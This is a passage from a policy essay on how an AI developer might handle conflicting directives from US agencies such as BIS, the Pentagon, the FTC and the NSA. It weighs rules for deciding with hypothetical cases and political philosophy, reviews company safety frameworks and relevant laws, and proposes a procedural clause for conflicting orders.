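| Safeguard | The Pentagon will renew a contract only if the developer removes a safeguard that stops the model from choosing targets alone | CAISI wants the safeguard in every copy | NSPM-11, which penalizes vendors that repeatedly limit the government's use | The model is too unreliable to choose targets |
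| Silence | The NSA asks the developer to tell nobody about a flaw in software it supplies to banks | A bank regulator's rule requires it to warn the banks within three days | Nothing | The banks are at risk |

In the release case, the developer cannot yet tell foreign users from American ones. It can satisfy both agencies by waiting, so the two messages do not strictly conflict. The case is still worth including because some of the rules give the wrong answer. The withdrawal case has a loose precedent from 2021, when the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete algorithms it had built with its users' photos.

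### The President's latest word and the strictest directive

The argument for following the President has three premises:

1. Voters elect the President, but they don't elect agency officials.
2. When two of those officials disagree, the President can overrule either of them.
3. The President's latest statement therefore tells the developer what to do.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, appealed to the democratic part of this argument during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" he asked, as quoted by the podcast host Wiblin (2026).

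The third premise is the weakest. In the release case, the President's post does not withdraw the BIS letter, so a developer that launches is violating an export order. Its defense would be that it relied on a social media post rather than a signed letter. The rule gives no answer in the silence case or in the many disputes between agencies that never reach the President.

Following the strictest directive, as a cautious lawyer might prefer, doesn't resolve a conflict between directives. The argument for this rule is that a company that meets the stricter of two requirements also meets the looser one, and that too much caution seldom hurts anyone. But meeting the stricter directive guarantees meeting the looser one only if the looser one permits everything the stricter one permits. The developer can then satisfy both by obeying the stricter one, so it has no conflict unless it can't obey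 the stricter one, in which case it can't follow the rule either.

In the withdrawal case, the FTC forbids the developer from keeping the model running and the Pentagon forbids it from stopping, so neither directive is stricter. The developer could instead treat the directive with the heaviest penalty as the strictest, but then it would be obeying whoever threatened it most. The idea that caution seldom does harm is also doubtful, since telling nobody about a flaw and telling every bank about it can both feel cautious.

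### Legal power and expertise

The case for following the clearest statutory authority also has three premises: agencies have only the powers the law gives them, a company need not obey an agency acting outside those powers, and the company can tell which agency is acting within them. The third premise is often false, because a company with a few hours to decide will seldom judge an agency's authority better than a court would. Two courts took different views of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, and no court ruled on Commerce's June letter.

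A developer can at least look for signs of a lawful process. *Anthropic vs. DoW #5* cites Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, who says the usual procedure for barring a distrusted contractor requires notice, a chance to respond, an official insulated from political pressure, and judicial review. If these are missing, the developer has reason to doubt the order but not proof that it is unlawful, because some statutes let an agency skip notice in an emergency.

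Even so, this rule works well in the withdrawal case. The FTC's order takes precedence over a contract. Standard federal procurement terms can excuse a contractor for failing to deliver because of the government's own acts, so a contractor that obeys one agency usually has some protection from another. But the excuse applies only if the contractor was not at fault, and this developer misused the records, so it might owe the Pentagon damages. It should still follow the FTC's order, because a company can lawfully break a contract if it pays damages, but paying fines would not make it lawful to defy the FTC.

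In the safeguard case, neither agency has statutory power to compel the developer, so the rule leaves the choice to the developer. In the silence case, the rule implies that the developer should follow the bank regulator, unless officials have lawfully classified the information or the developer has agreed to keep it secret.

The argument for following the most expert officials is simpler. A developer should choose the action with the best results, and those officials are the best at predicting results. This assumes that the decision depends on only one subject. In the release case, CAISI may know what the model can do while BIS knows which foreign buyers are trying to get it. In the withdrawal case, the FTC understands privacy and the Pentagon understands military operations, but neither has any special skill at comparing a privacy violation with a danger to soldiers.

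The rule works best in the safeguard case, because CAISI probably knows more than the Pentagon about how often such models make mistakes. But the Pentagon may know more about what soldiers lose by not using them. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) cites evidence from Ukraine that AI-enabled systems hit three to four times as many of their targets, sometimes without meaningful human oversight. Whether a commander should accept an error rate measured in a laboratory also depends on what soldiers would lose without the model.

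### The developer's own judgment

The argument for a developer relying on its own judgment is that it usually knows its model better than any agency does, and that an official's order doesn't remove its moral responsibility for what it helps people do. On this view, the developer should do what it thinks safest when officials disagree.

This argument also assumes that money, pride and fear do not distort the developer's idea of what is safe. *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, published on Schneier on Security, suggests that Anthropic's image as a hero to civil libertarians may well be worth more to it than the contracts it lost. The essay praises Amodei's stance but calls it "primarily posturing". That may be unfair to him, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is acting on principle when doing so is also good for business.

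Stratechery, Ben Thompson's technology newsletter, similarly complained in June 2026 that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. The worry applies to developers in general. In the release case, the developer has spent a lot of money on the model and thinks its safeguards are good enough. It may be right, but it would probably think so even if they weren't.

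Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, directors breach their duty if they knowingly cause their company to break the law, even if they expect the company to profit. A board that launched the model despite a valid BIS letter would therefore wrong its shareholders as well as the government.

The developer's judgment should count for much more when it chooses among lawful options. Nobody in the safeguard case has ordered the company to sell, so it may decline to supply a system it believes will kill the wrong people. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". That position is consistent with refusing to sell Claude for two uses. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, adds that the Pentagon had agreed to Anthropic's restrictions in the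 original contract and was now trying to change it.

### Reversible compliance while seeking a ruling

A developer that doesn't know which directive will prevail can try to avoid mistakes it cannot undo. This approach assumes that reversible mistakes do less harm, and that a ruling will arrive before the temporary arrangement does permanent damage. The second assumption is weaker, since LightSquared's network, for example, never started. Even prompt rulings may not settle much. *Anthropic's supply chain designation* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, notes that the early decisions in Anthropic's case were split.

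A ruling can also come from an agency, which can clarify its order in writing, grant an extension or agree to an exception. Any of these may be faster than a judge's ruling.

The developer also has to consider which effects of its decision can be reversed. In the withdrawal case, it can suspend the model without deleting it and ask the FTC or a court to postpone the deletion. If the order is later overturned, the developer can restart the model the same day, but that would not help soldiers who needed it during the suspension. The developer should therefore ask before Friday for a short delay for military users, and suspend the service if it doesn't get one.

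In the silence case, the developer can warn the banks later but can't take back a warning, which favors waiting for a limited time. Suppose each day of silence brings a 1 percent chance that criminals will find the flaw and steal $500 million, for an expected loss of $5 million a day. Suppose also that warning the banks would ruin an NSA operation worth $40 million, and that there is a 50 percent chance that officials who can postpone the warning will do so. Waiting for their answer then saves an expected $20 million, which justifies at most four days of silence. The regulator's deadline comes after three days, so the developer should ask immediately and warn the banks on the third day if nobody has lawfully excused it.

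Some existing rules provide for requests to delay disclosure. Since 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required public companies to disclose cyber incidents within four business days of judging them material. The NSA cannot postpone this on its own, but the Attorney General can, by telling the commission in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

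### How the rules compare

| Rule | Release | Withdrawal | Safeguard | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's latest word | Launch, unlawfully | Keep running, unlawfully | Remove it | No answer |
| Strictest directive | Wait | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Clearest statutory authority | Wait | Withdraw and delete | Developer may choose | Warn the banks |
| Most expertise | Unclear | No answer | Probably keep it | Unclear |
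| Own safety judgment | Launch, unlawfully | Keep running, unlawfully | Keep it | Warn the banks |
| Most reversible course | Wait and apply for a license | Suspend, and ask to postpone deletion | Keep it while negotiating | Ask for a postponement, then warn by day three |

The developer should combine two of the rules, since none is good enough alone. It should use legal authority to decide which directives bind it. If that is unclear, or if compliance would destroy something, it should take the most reversible lawful course while it seeks an answer. It can then use its own judgment on whatever the law leaves open, treating the experts' views as evidence. Under this approach, the developer waits in the release case, suspends the model in the withdrawal case, keeps the safeguard, and warns the banks by the deadline.

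This approach is least satisfying when an order is plainly lawful but seriously wrong. The developer can challenge it or lobby against it, and can often stop the activity the order concerns. In 2013 Ladar Levison closed Lavabit, the encrypted email service Edward Snowden had used, after a court made him hand over keys that could expose all his customers. A developer whose contract forbids it to stop would find this harder.

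### Where a duty to obey comes from

Obedience can help a developer avoid penalties and mistakes, but philosophers also ask whether an authority's directives create a moral duty to obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out an influential answer from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Under his "normal justification thesis", a person normally has authority over others if they would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying that person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

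Raz added two conditions. An authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Its directives then replace those people's own weighing of those reasons, rather than adding one more reason to weigh. For example, a driver who obeys a speed limit doesn't recalculate the safe speed at every bend.

On this view, an agency's expertise matters a great deal, because an agency that knows less than the developer usually cannot help it act better. Officials may also have other relevant advantages, such as being better at coordinating many companies or less biased about a company's product than its owners are. An agency can have authority over only some developers, or only on some subjects. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz acknowledged that many readers found his account implausible, and he revised parts of it.

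Democratic theories start from the fact that citizens have to live under common rules although they disagree about what the rules should be. Voting gives each citizen an equal say, so someone who ignores the result because they think it mistaken claims more say than everyone else. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a version in which only the democratic assembly has authority of its own, and executive agencies are instruments for carrying out its decisions. An agency that exceeds its statute therefore cannot claim obedience on the ground that Congress was elected.

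Viehoff argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that states have "authority gaps", meaning laws that consent, coordination or expertise do not make morally binding on everyone they cover. There may be fewer such gaps if a law's democratic origin can sometimes create a duty to obey. A developer that knows more about software than a bank regulator might still have to follow the regulator's rule, because the elected legislature gave the regulator the power to make it. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* likewise argues that Raz's test does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate.

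The two views lead to the same answer in the withdrawal case. The developer is a poor judge of its own misuse of medical records, so Raz's test favors the FTC, as does the statute under which the FTC acts. The two views probably lead to the same answer in the silence case too. Raz required directives to rest on reasons that apply to the people who receive them, and a software supplier has a much stronger reason to protect its customers than to protect the NSA's spying operation.

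Raz's view and the democratic view lead to different conclusions in the release case. A follower of Raz would ask whether BIS knows something that CAISI and the developer don't. If BIS acted on a rumor, the developer would have little moral obligation to comply with its letter, even if the statute were clear. On the democratic view, the main question is whether Congress gave BIS the power to send the letter. If it did, the developer has a duty to comply even if BIS is probably wrong about the model.

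They also differ on the safeguard. Raz's test could give CAISI authority over the developer merely because CAISI understands the model's failures better. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected to this feature of the theory, arguing that a client may do better by following a financial adviser's instructions, but the adviser has no right to demand that she do so. Likewise, CAISI's findings should change what the developer believes about the model, but they don't create a duty to obey. This seems the best way to use expertise in all four cases.

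### Choosing between two legitimate authorities

Raz's theory has a problem when two genuine authorities disagree. *Authorities*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the legal philosopher Nicole Roughan, explains that if a legitimate directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the reasons, the subject must choose between two directives without going back to those reasons. A developer that decided the release case by making its own estimate of the model's danger would not be deferring to either agency. If it may not make that estimate, it needs another basis for choosing.

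Statutory authority can give a developer a basis for choosing between conflicting directives. The developer can ask which agency Congress empowered without reopening the question of how dangerous the model is. The answer may be uncertain, but lawyers and courts have practice in answering such questions.

Roughan's solution is that no authority is fully legitimate unless it relates properly to the others, for example by consulting or deferring to them. On that view, the BIS letter would carry less weight if BIS had ignored what CAISI and the other departments knew. The reviewer replies that the subject would find it even harder to judge the relationships between authorities than to judge the authorities themselves. The reviewer also thinks somebody eventually has to make a final decision when authorities can use force. Both replies are persuasive for a developer with a deadline, because it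 can complain afterward that the agencies failed to consult each other but can rarely investigate this before it has to act.

### Whether companies owe the same duty as citizens

Consent is a better basis for a company's duties than for a citizen's. David Hume argued that people don't consent to a government merely by staying in the country where they were born, just as a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. A developer that signs a government contract does consent, but only to the terms it signed. In the safeguard case, the Pentagon is asking for a new term, which the existing contract doesn't oblige the developer to accept.

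Companies also have a duty of fairness to competitors. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* considers whether businesses must obey the law even when competition pushes them to break it, and draws on Kant's test of whether one could consistently endorse others doing the same. A developer that ignored an export order while its rivals obeyed theirs would gain customers because it was the exception. It could not consistently endorse every developer doing this, because its advantage would then disappear.

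A company may also have too much power over public decisions. Arnold (2025) argues in *The Democratic Case Against Corporate Activism* that companies violate citizens' right to an equal say when they take sides on contested political questions. He imagines friends who vote to go to a pizzeria, but the one who owns the car jangles the keys and suggests somewhere else. He thinks large companies have a similar "veto button".

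A developer that refuses to supply its model to the military has less control over military decisions if the military can use other models. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of models with downloadable weights, so it could do without any one supplier. If a developer had the only adequate model, its refusal would come closer to a veto. Congress has provided for indispensable suppliers in the Defense Production Act, so officials could lawfully seek to compel the company to supply its model instead of punishing it for refusing.

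Wiblin answers the democratic objection partly with a YouGov/Economist poll, in which nearly twice as many Americans supported letting AI companies restrict military uses as said the military should use the tools however it wants. The poll is useful evidence against the claim that Anthropic was defying the public, but public support in a poll doesn't give the company any authority.

### Picking a favorite agency

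If developers can choose which agency to follow, they can pick the answer they like. Suppose five agencies each have a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that needs only one approval would get it 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83), compared with 30 percent if there were only one agency.

The developer may not realize that it is favoring the agency whose position suits it. In the release case, it could sincerely describe CAISI as the real expert and BIS as an office that knows nothing about AI. It should ask whether it would still have deferred to CAISI, and held back the release, if CAISI had objected and BIS had raised no concerns. If it would have released anyway, CAISI's expertise was not its reason for siding with CAISI.

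Relying on legal authority reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a company can always pay a lawyer to find reasons to doubt an order it dislikes. The lawyer should examine a message the company likes just as closely.

Companies also don't always favor the most permissive agency. A developer might welcome a security objection that keeps a rival from using its model, or follow the stricter agency to improve its reputation. In either case, it would be using one agency's directive as an excuse to do what it already wanted.

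### Rewarding whoever threatens most

The opposite worry is that a developer will obey whichever official it fears most. A threat can give a company a reason to comply without giving it a duty to do so. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* uses the example of a dictator's child whose father's government will respond with violence if anyone disobeys the child's orders. People would be wise to obey the child, but the child has no more right to their obedience than any other child.

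Giving in also invites more threats. If an official gains G when a developer gives in, loses C by making the threat, and expects the developer to give in with probability p, the threat is worthwhile when pG is greater than C. With G = 10 and C = 4, the threat is worthwhile whenever the developer is more than 40 percent likely to give in. A developer that gives in to everyone makes every such threat worthwhile. If a developer instead obeys lawful orders but contests unlawful ones, officials can still enforce the law, but they gain less by going beyond it.

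Thompson thought resistance was unrealistic in Anthropic's case. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Gruber (2026), that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". Wiblin accepts that the argument may predict how powerful governments behave, but objects that it doesn't make their behavior acceptable. He also doubts that it explains what the Pentagon did. A government that feared private companies were building something like nuclear weapons would presumably have regulated all of them, instead of punishing one for refusing contract terms.

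Many commentators wanted Anthropic to refuse. EFF (2026), the digital rights group, urged it to stand by its limits on weapons and surveillance. More than 30 former defense officials and technology policy leaders asked Congress to investigate the Pentagon's threat, according to *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*, by the advocacy group Protect Democracy. David Silver, who teaches business ethics, goes further in *Businesses have a moral responsibility to stand up to autocrats* (UBC Magazine). In *Anthropic’s Fight With the Pentagon* (republished by Talking Points Memo), he argues that a company is responsible to the whole democratic constitutional order rather than to a particular administration.

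Silver's principle is attractive, but a developer could abuse it by calling every unwelcome order autocratic. A safer test is whether officials have claimed a power the law doesn't give them, or are using a lawful power to punish criticism. A developer can take either complaint to court, where someone else decides.

An article in Lawfare compares Anthropic's position with that of law firms and Harvard University, which the administration also pressured. In 2025 nine law firms made deals to escape or avoid punitive executive orders, promising a total of about $940 million in free legal work. Four other firms sued, and all four won in district court. Their victories helped firms that had taken no risk, which is one reason each company is tempted to let another challenge the government. OpenAI had a similar temptation in February 2026, when it could take the Pentagon's business while Anthropic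 bore the consequences of the dispute.

A developer can sue the government without disobeying it. Anthropic obeyed Commerce's June order but sued over the Pentagon's designations, which did not order it to do anything. Qwest asked for legal process, and Apple objected in court. Each company had an option other than doing everything an official wanted or breaking the law.

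## What laws and company policies should say about conflicts

Qwest, Apple and Anthropic each had to work out a response after an official made a demand. Developers could settle much of their response in advance, and legislators could decide beforehand which of two conflicting directives takes precedence. Some laws already set that order for particular conflicts, but the leading developers' published policies mostly omit the subject.

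### Company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for deciding which safeguards a dangerous model needs. They wrote these mainly to deal with risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they understandably paid little attention to conflicts between government agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has no clause on conflicting government directives. Where legal requirements "exceed or differ from" the policy, Anthropic promises to address them in separate documents. This covers differences between the policy and a law, but not between two agencies. Some other provisions would still help. A designated officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, and so should notice a Pentagon term that requires the company to drop a safeguard. Anthropic also publishes risk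 reports every three to six months, and promises to keep the safeguards they describe or report noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. If an agency's order caused a departure, readers would at least learn that something had changed.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a person he designates makes all final decisions about releasing a model. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. An internal advisory group can urgently review a fast-developing risk. That process would suit a government order with a deadline of a few hours, but only a risk can trigger it. OpenAI also promised to halt development of any model that reached its "Critical" level of danger until it had specified suitable safeguards. This promise could conflict with a Pentagon contract that required regular upgrades, and OpenAI's decision rules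 don't cover that case. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a separate framework for complying with California's AI law and a European code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI listed incident response and model reporting among the framework's subjects, but not conflicting orders.

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind says it aims to tell "appropriate government authorities" about a model that poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it does not name those authorities. The framework's one-paragraph governance section mentions "escalation procedures" without describing any. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section thin.

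Anthropic left a similar gap when Commerce lifted its export controls. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reports that the company promised "government partners" early access to its models and fast warnings about ways around their safeguards, but it is unclear which partner would hear first. Companies may be avoiding names because responsibilities keep moving between agencies, but they could keep a list outside the framework and update it when officials change.

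### Instructions to the models

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish rules for how their models should treat instructions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, has Claude take instructions from Anthropic, from businesses that build products on Claude, and from users. It gives governments no separate rank, so an agency that buys access has the same authority as any other customer. Claude should treat a Commerce Department letter pasted into a chat as information, not as an order. OpenAI's Model Spec likewise ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from developers and users, and gives quoted text no authority by default.

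This approach is sensible because a model can't call the Commerce Department during a conversation to verify a letter. It means the company's staff have to resolve any conflict between agencies and then change the model or its settings.

Anthropic's constitution includes a test of legitimacy, which asks Claude to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they act openly. It also forbids Claude to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control. OpenAI's prohibitions include using its models for mass surveillance. Such rules might stop a model from helping with a coup. But the Commerce Department and the Pentagon would both normally pass Anthropic's test, so it cannot determine whose directive should prevail when they conflict.

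Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says that some specialized models do not fully fit it. An official who wants to know how a military version would treat an order may therefore have to ask the company.

### The White House Accord

Under the Accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord created no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

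*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

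None of the four layers deals with conflicting directives, and the Accord could create a new conflict. An auditor assessing a model's hacking skills would want to see what the model had found, while the NSA might ask the company to show such findings only to people with security clearances. If the NSA only asked, neither request would be binding. The company might satisfy both by hiring an auditor with cleared staff, which it should consider before December 31.

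A company that took a complaint about the Pentagon to the Super Intelligence Force, which agreed on the dates with the companies, would have reason to doubt that the force was neutral. Stan reports that its vice chairs include Emil Michael, who negotiated against Anthropic for the Pentagon. The board committees look more useful, because each could review how its own company had handled conflicting orders.

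### Laws that settle a conflict in advance

The Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on cyber incidents settles a conflict between a duty to disclose and a demand for secrecy. The Attorney General can postpone a public company's disclosure for up to 30 days, then for up to another 30, and in extraordinary national security cases for up to a final 60. To delay any longer, the company needs an exemption from the commission. AT&T used the rule in 2024, after hackers took call records of nearly all its mobile customers. The company learned of the theft in April, the Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T told the public in July.

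The rule works because one official, the Attorney General, decides in writing, and the company must disclose if he or she does nothing. An agency that wants the company to stay silent has to persuade the Attorney General, so the company does not have to judge whether the agency is right.

The SEC also removed a direct conflict between two federal rules. When it adopted its own disclosure rule in 2023, an FCC rule barred phone companies from revealing certain breaches of customer data until seven business days after they had told the Secret Service and the FBI. A phone company might have had to disclose a breach on the fourth day while being forbidden to do so until the seventh, so the SEC let such companies wait. This remedy is simple, but officials have to notice the conflict beforehand, which is much easier with published rules than with letters to individual companies.

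California's SB 53, the 2025 law on large AI developers, mainly removes duplicate requirements. The state's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California treats it as complying with the state's reporting rule as long as it meets that standard. If the developer fails to meet it, it violates the California law. The office would have trouble designating the White House's August testing framework, even if the framework covered incidents, because it is secret.

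Under another provision, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A developer could therefore honor a secrecy term in a Pentagon contract without breaking California law. But a developer and a friendly agency could write such a term to avoid reporting, and California would have no part in the negotiation.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has three devices for different problems:

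- Each member state must name one authority as a single point of contact. This helps a company that does not know whom to ask, but the other authorities keep their powers.
- The European Commission alone enforces the act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI make. This prevents 27 governments from reading those rules in 27 ways.
- The act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. This keeps civilian regulators and armies from giving conflicting orders about the same system under the act.

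The word "exclusively" limits the last device. If a company sells one system to an army and a hospital, the act still covers the hospital's use, and a change that regulators require for the hospital may affect the army's copy too. The Commission's exclusive power also covers only this act. In 2023 Italy's privacy regulator used data protection law to restrict ChatGPT, which was unavailable there for about a month. The regulator could do the same today.

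### A clause for conflicting orders

Each of these laws covers conflicts that legislators or regulators foresaw. Handling a letter like Commerce's from June 2026 requires a general procedure, which none of the documents above provides. The clause in this table is a new proposal, although most of its parts have a precedent.

| Part | Proposed rule | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The order is written and signed, and the developer confirms it by calling a number it already has | The Attorney General's written notice under the securities rule; the call is new |
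| Legal basis | The order cites the statute or contract term that makes it binding, or states that it is a request | Departments that oppose an export license must cite a statute and a regulation |
| Contacts | Each agency and the developer name one person who can be reached at any hour | The EU's single points of contact |
| Notice | The developer tells every agency whose directive is affected; if it legally cannot, the issuing agency must | Commerce's referral of license applications to other departments |
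| Default | Until someone decides, the developer takes the most reversible lawful course, and no agency may penalize it for that | Mostly new |
| Deadline | Affected agencies answer within 24 hours, and an official named in advance decides within 48; without a decision, the order lapses after 30 days unless a department head renews it | The time limits in export licensing and the securities rule |
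| Record | The government publishes the order, its legal basis and the outcome, or gives a sealed version to Congress and the developer's auditor | Anthropic's promise to disclose that it has redacted something |

Stating the legal basis for an order would expose some weak orders immediately. For example, if an official tried to block a release by citing section 3 of Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity, which disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing, the developer would know that the directive was a request rather than a binding order.

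A developer could adopt its half of the clause immediately. It can name a contact, confirm orders, warn other agencies and keep records without anyone's permission, unless secrecy rules forbid it. A contract could bind the agency that signs it. The promise not to penalize the developer is harder to secure, because only Congress can bind every agency. But an agency can sometimes offer similar protection in its own field. For example, after Commerce restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019, it soon issued a 90-day license so that existing networks and phones could keep working, and extended it several times.

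The President can usually settle a disagreement between two departments if a statute permits the result, so he could name the deciding official by executive order. That official should not work for either department.

### The clause applied to one order

Suppose that on Tuesday, April 6, 2027, BIS tells a developer that, starting at 6 p.m., no foreign national may use its newest model without a license. The developer also has a Pentagon contract to provide the model without interruption to everyone who runs supply depots at American bases in Germany and Japan. About 300 of those workers are German or Japanese civilians. BIS forbids the developer to serve them and the contract requires it to, so no technical fix would let it obey both.

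| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 4:00 p.m. | The letter arrives by email. The developer's contact calls BIS and confirms it by 4:15 |
| 4:45 p.m. | Lawyers find that the letter cites an export regulation and that it conflicts with the depot contract |
| 5:00 p.m. | The developer tells BIS and the Pentagon about the conflict and what it will do at 6:00 |
| 6:00 p.m. | It suspends the 300 workers and every public user whose nationality it cannot verify. American depot staff keep their access, and the developer deletes nothing |
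| Wednesday, 5:00 p.m. | The Pentagon asks for an exception. BIS objects that someone could steal the workers' passwords |
| Thursday, 5:00 p.m. | The named official tells BIS to license the 300 workers for 30 days, if they log in only from depot computers |
| April 16 | The government publishes a notice of the order and the exception, and seals the names of the bases |

The developer follows BIS first because willfully violating an export order can be a crime, while interrupting the service is at most a breach of contract. Under the clause, the Pentagon could not punish the developer for the two-day interruption. The Pentagon would also have an hour to prepare, instead of learning about the order when the service stopped.

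The clause does much less for the public, because a procedure for conflicts does not make a harsh order milder. American customers who cannot prove their nationality still lose the model on Tuesday evening, as Anthropic's did in June 2026, and no other agency's directive protects them. To restore their access, the developer would have to build identity checks, persuade BIS to change the order or challenge it in court.

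### Urgency, secrecy and officials who ignore the clause

The 48-hour period wouldn't matter in most emergencies, because the order takes effect while the agencies argue and the only delay is the phone call to check it. If someone credible warns that attackers are using a model at that moment, the developer can pause it before calling, since it can restart the model if the warning is false. The developer should never hand over or delete model weights before checking, because those demands would be the most useful to an impostor.

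The clause works badly when every option does immediate and permanent harm. One agency might order a shutdown to stop an attack while another insisted that hospitals needed the model that night. The deciding official would then need a deputy on duty who could rule within an hour. Officials would be tempted to call every dispute urgent, so a department head should have to sign any claim of urgency.

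Secret orders are harder to handle, because a developer that may not mention an order cannot warn the other agencies about it. The clause requires the issuing agency to warn them, but the developer cannot check that it did. The developer could at least require a signed statement naming the officials who had been told. The phone companies that helped the NSA after 2001 had letters about the program's legality but no such statement.

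Rules for secret conflicts could also borrow from the law on national security letters, which let the FBI demand certain customer records and forbid the company to reveal the demand. If the company objects to the secrecy, the government has 30 days to ask a judge to enforce it. Companies may also publish how many letters they receive in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. AI developers could report secret conflicts in a similar way, but there are so few developers that even a range might reveal secret information. Reporting to the congressional intelligence committees would be safer.

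An administration could also ignore the clause. If the clause existed only in an executive order, the President could waive it informally, and a developer probably could not enforce it. A statute would be stronger, especially if it gave developers a defense against penalties. The Paperwork Reduction Act, for example, bars the government from penalizing anyone for ignoring a federal form that lacks a valid control number from the White House budget office when one is required. Congress could likewise bar penalties for ignoring an order that was unsigned or cited no legal basis. Agencies would then have a reason to follow the procedure even if nobody in the White House cared about it. Courts have not let people use the paperwork defense to escape duties that a statute itself imposes, such as filing a tax return, and they would probably limit this defense in the same way.

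A defense against penalties would not stop officials from canceling a developer's contracts or denouncing the company. In those cases, the developer's own records would help it most. When Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in August 2026, she relied partly on the fact that the Pentagon's files contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. A developer could prove such an omission more easily if it had recorded each call, each request for a legal basis and each alternative it offered.
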